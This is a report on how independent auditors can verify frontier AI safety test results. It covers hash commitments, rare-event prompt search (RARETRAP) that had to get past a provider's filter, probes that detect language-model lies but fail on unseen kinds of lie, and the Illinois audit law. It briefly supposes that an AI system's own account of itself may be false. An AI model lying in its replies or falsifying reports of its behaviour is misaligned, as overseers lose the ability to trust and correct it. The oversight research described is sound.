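Access to the records does not show that they are complete or genuine. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it without being caught.

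| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | The system itself |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The provider |
| 2 | Records with a fingerprint lodged with an outside witness | Someone who fabricates the records before lodging the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records produced inside hardware that certifies what it ran | Nobody, if the hardware is sound |

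The fingerprint in grade 2 is a hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from a document. It is practically impossible to find a different document with the same hash. Before testing, a developer could publish the hash of a plan that states the number of tests, the templates, the judge, the harm threshold and the stopping rule. When the developer later reveals the plan, the auditor recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the auditor knows that the developer did not move the threshold after seeing the scores.

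A developer could still commit to ten plans and reveal only the one with the best result. To prevent that, the developer would have to file every plan in a public register, where the auditor could count them.

Hashes can also protect a random re-check. The developer hashes each of its 2,000 records, keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. The auditor draws 300 record numbers only after the hash is published. The developer then shows each chosen record with 11 intermediate hashes, which are enough to prove that the record belonged to the original set, and keeps the other 1,700 records private.

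A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less, because the developer could prove, without showing anyone a record, that a stated calculation on the committed records gives a count of zero. But if the judge had scored a harmful response 2, the proof would still confirm the wrong count.

Genuine records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and a hash of a partial page is still authentic. They recommend that every important record show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. For a safety evaluation, the records would include tests that crashed or ran out of time, which might otherwise be missing from the denominator.

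### The auditor's own queries

An auditor who can query the model does not have to rely on the developer's tests. If about 3,000 independent queries produced no harmful response, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.1% for the distribution of prompts the auditor used. Auditors need a more efficient method to bound the rate of rarer events.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RARETRAP, which needs only the model's responses and a severity score for each. It expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones.

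1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A small second model, the surrogate, supplies the vocabulary and a fixed rule for the conversion.
2. Send 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and score the responses.
3. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses. The lowest score among them becomes the new threshold.
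4. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, accepting a new prompt only if its response is still above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity.

Each round that keeps the top tenth multiplies the probability by 0.1. If there are *r* such rounds, and *h* of the final 1,000 prompts reach the target, the estimate is:

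$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,r}\times\frac{h}{1000}$$

The experiments measured wasteful behaviour instead of dangerous content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final prompts produced responses that reached 20,000. Multiplying a factor of 0.1 for each of the three thresholds by 0.335 for the last step gives an estimate of about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

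#### How far the estimates can be trusted

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four cases, running RARETRAP five times in each. The average of the five estimates always fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered and say they have not validated much smaller ones. Their lowest estimate for a commercial model is about one in 4,300, so the study does not support a claim about harm with a probability of one in a million.

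The probabilities also depend on an artificial set of prompts. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, ran past 20,000 tokens on all of the first 200 prompts, which would make it unusable if ordinary requests had the same effect. The choice of surrogate can also change the estimate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated chance of an overlong response was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% with a different one. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as comparisons between models on the same prompts and caution against reading them as rates in deployment.

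An audit for severe harm may also fail if the model either refuses completely or complies completely, because the method reaches its target through responses of increasing severity. It can give biased estimates when many responses share a score, as they would on a scale from 0 to 4. Outside auditors also have to get past the provider's safeguards. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, although this share fell to about 30% by the last round.

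### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers often refuse to let auditors look inside their models. Goyal and colleagues asked whether more queries or more computing power could make up for this. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied three resources:

- access, from the model's final output alone to its internal activity, layer by layer
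- data, meaning the number of queries or responses the auditor could use
- compute, measured by the size of the probe

The researchers measured the probe's performance on three tasks for every combination of resources. Plotting the combinations that perform equally well shows how much of one resource can replace another.

| Task | Models audited | Most useful resource |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute |
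| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access, mostly to one internal layer |

In the first task, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

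In the second task, probes that used only the model's yes-or-no predictions did about as well as guessing, however many queries the auditor made. Goyal and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, and access to the last internal layer added another 0.06. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

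For lie detection, 100 replies with access to one internal layer gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 replies without it. Using 3,000 replies with that access gave 0.98. Extra replies could therefore make up for some of the missing access but not all of it, except in Mistral, one of the four models, where they could make up for all of it.

These detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. With maximum data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some models and kinds of lie it was close to chance. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. An auditor who negotiated for deep access to catch deception might therefore gain little if the deception took a form the detectors had not been trained on.

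The level curves also somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve, because each point shows the best of 64 runs on the test data. Although none of the tasks involved rare events, the first two are useful guides to the example release. The rate of harm per response is an average over outputs, like the gap between groups, so an auditor who wants to estimate it should negotiate for more tests before asking to see inside the model. An auditor who doubts that the reported responses are genuine has a problem more like the second task, which extra queries did not solve.

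### What auditors can demand in late 2026

American auditors still have few legal rights to see frontier developers' test records. The main law to change this is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large frontier developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

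The Act as written gives the auditor broad access. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, adds that reasonable security protocols apply and that the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied.

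An auditor could argue that checking a published risk assessment requires item-level results, but nobody will know how well that argument works until audits begin. The audit concerns compliance, so an auditor might complete it without estimating how often a model causes severe harm.

Everyone else will see much less. The developer only has to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report, within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026). The Act also requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This will make the figures easier to collect, but it won't restore the information lost by averaging.

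Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues observe that it defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers.

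Voluntary commitments may give some auditors access sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic also announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consultancy Accenture. These promises do not give other auditors a right to the same records. Goyal and colleagues also cite an October 2026 Reuters report on a dispute over how much of such reviews will become public.

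Auditors who negotiate their own terms can start from two existing standards described in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a voluntary checklist of minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A separate scheme defines four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. From AAL-2 up, auditors should have deep access for at least several months and be able to interview staff.

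Who hires the auditor matters as well as what the auditor can see. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade of independence only to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the developer and have enforceable rights of access. Auditors under the Illinois Act will have such rights, but the developer will still choose them.
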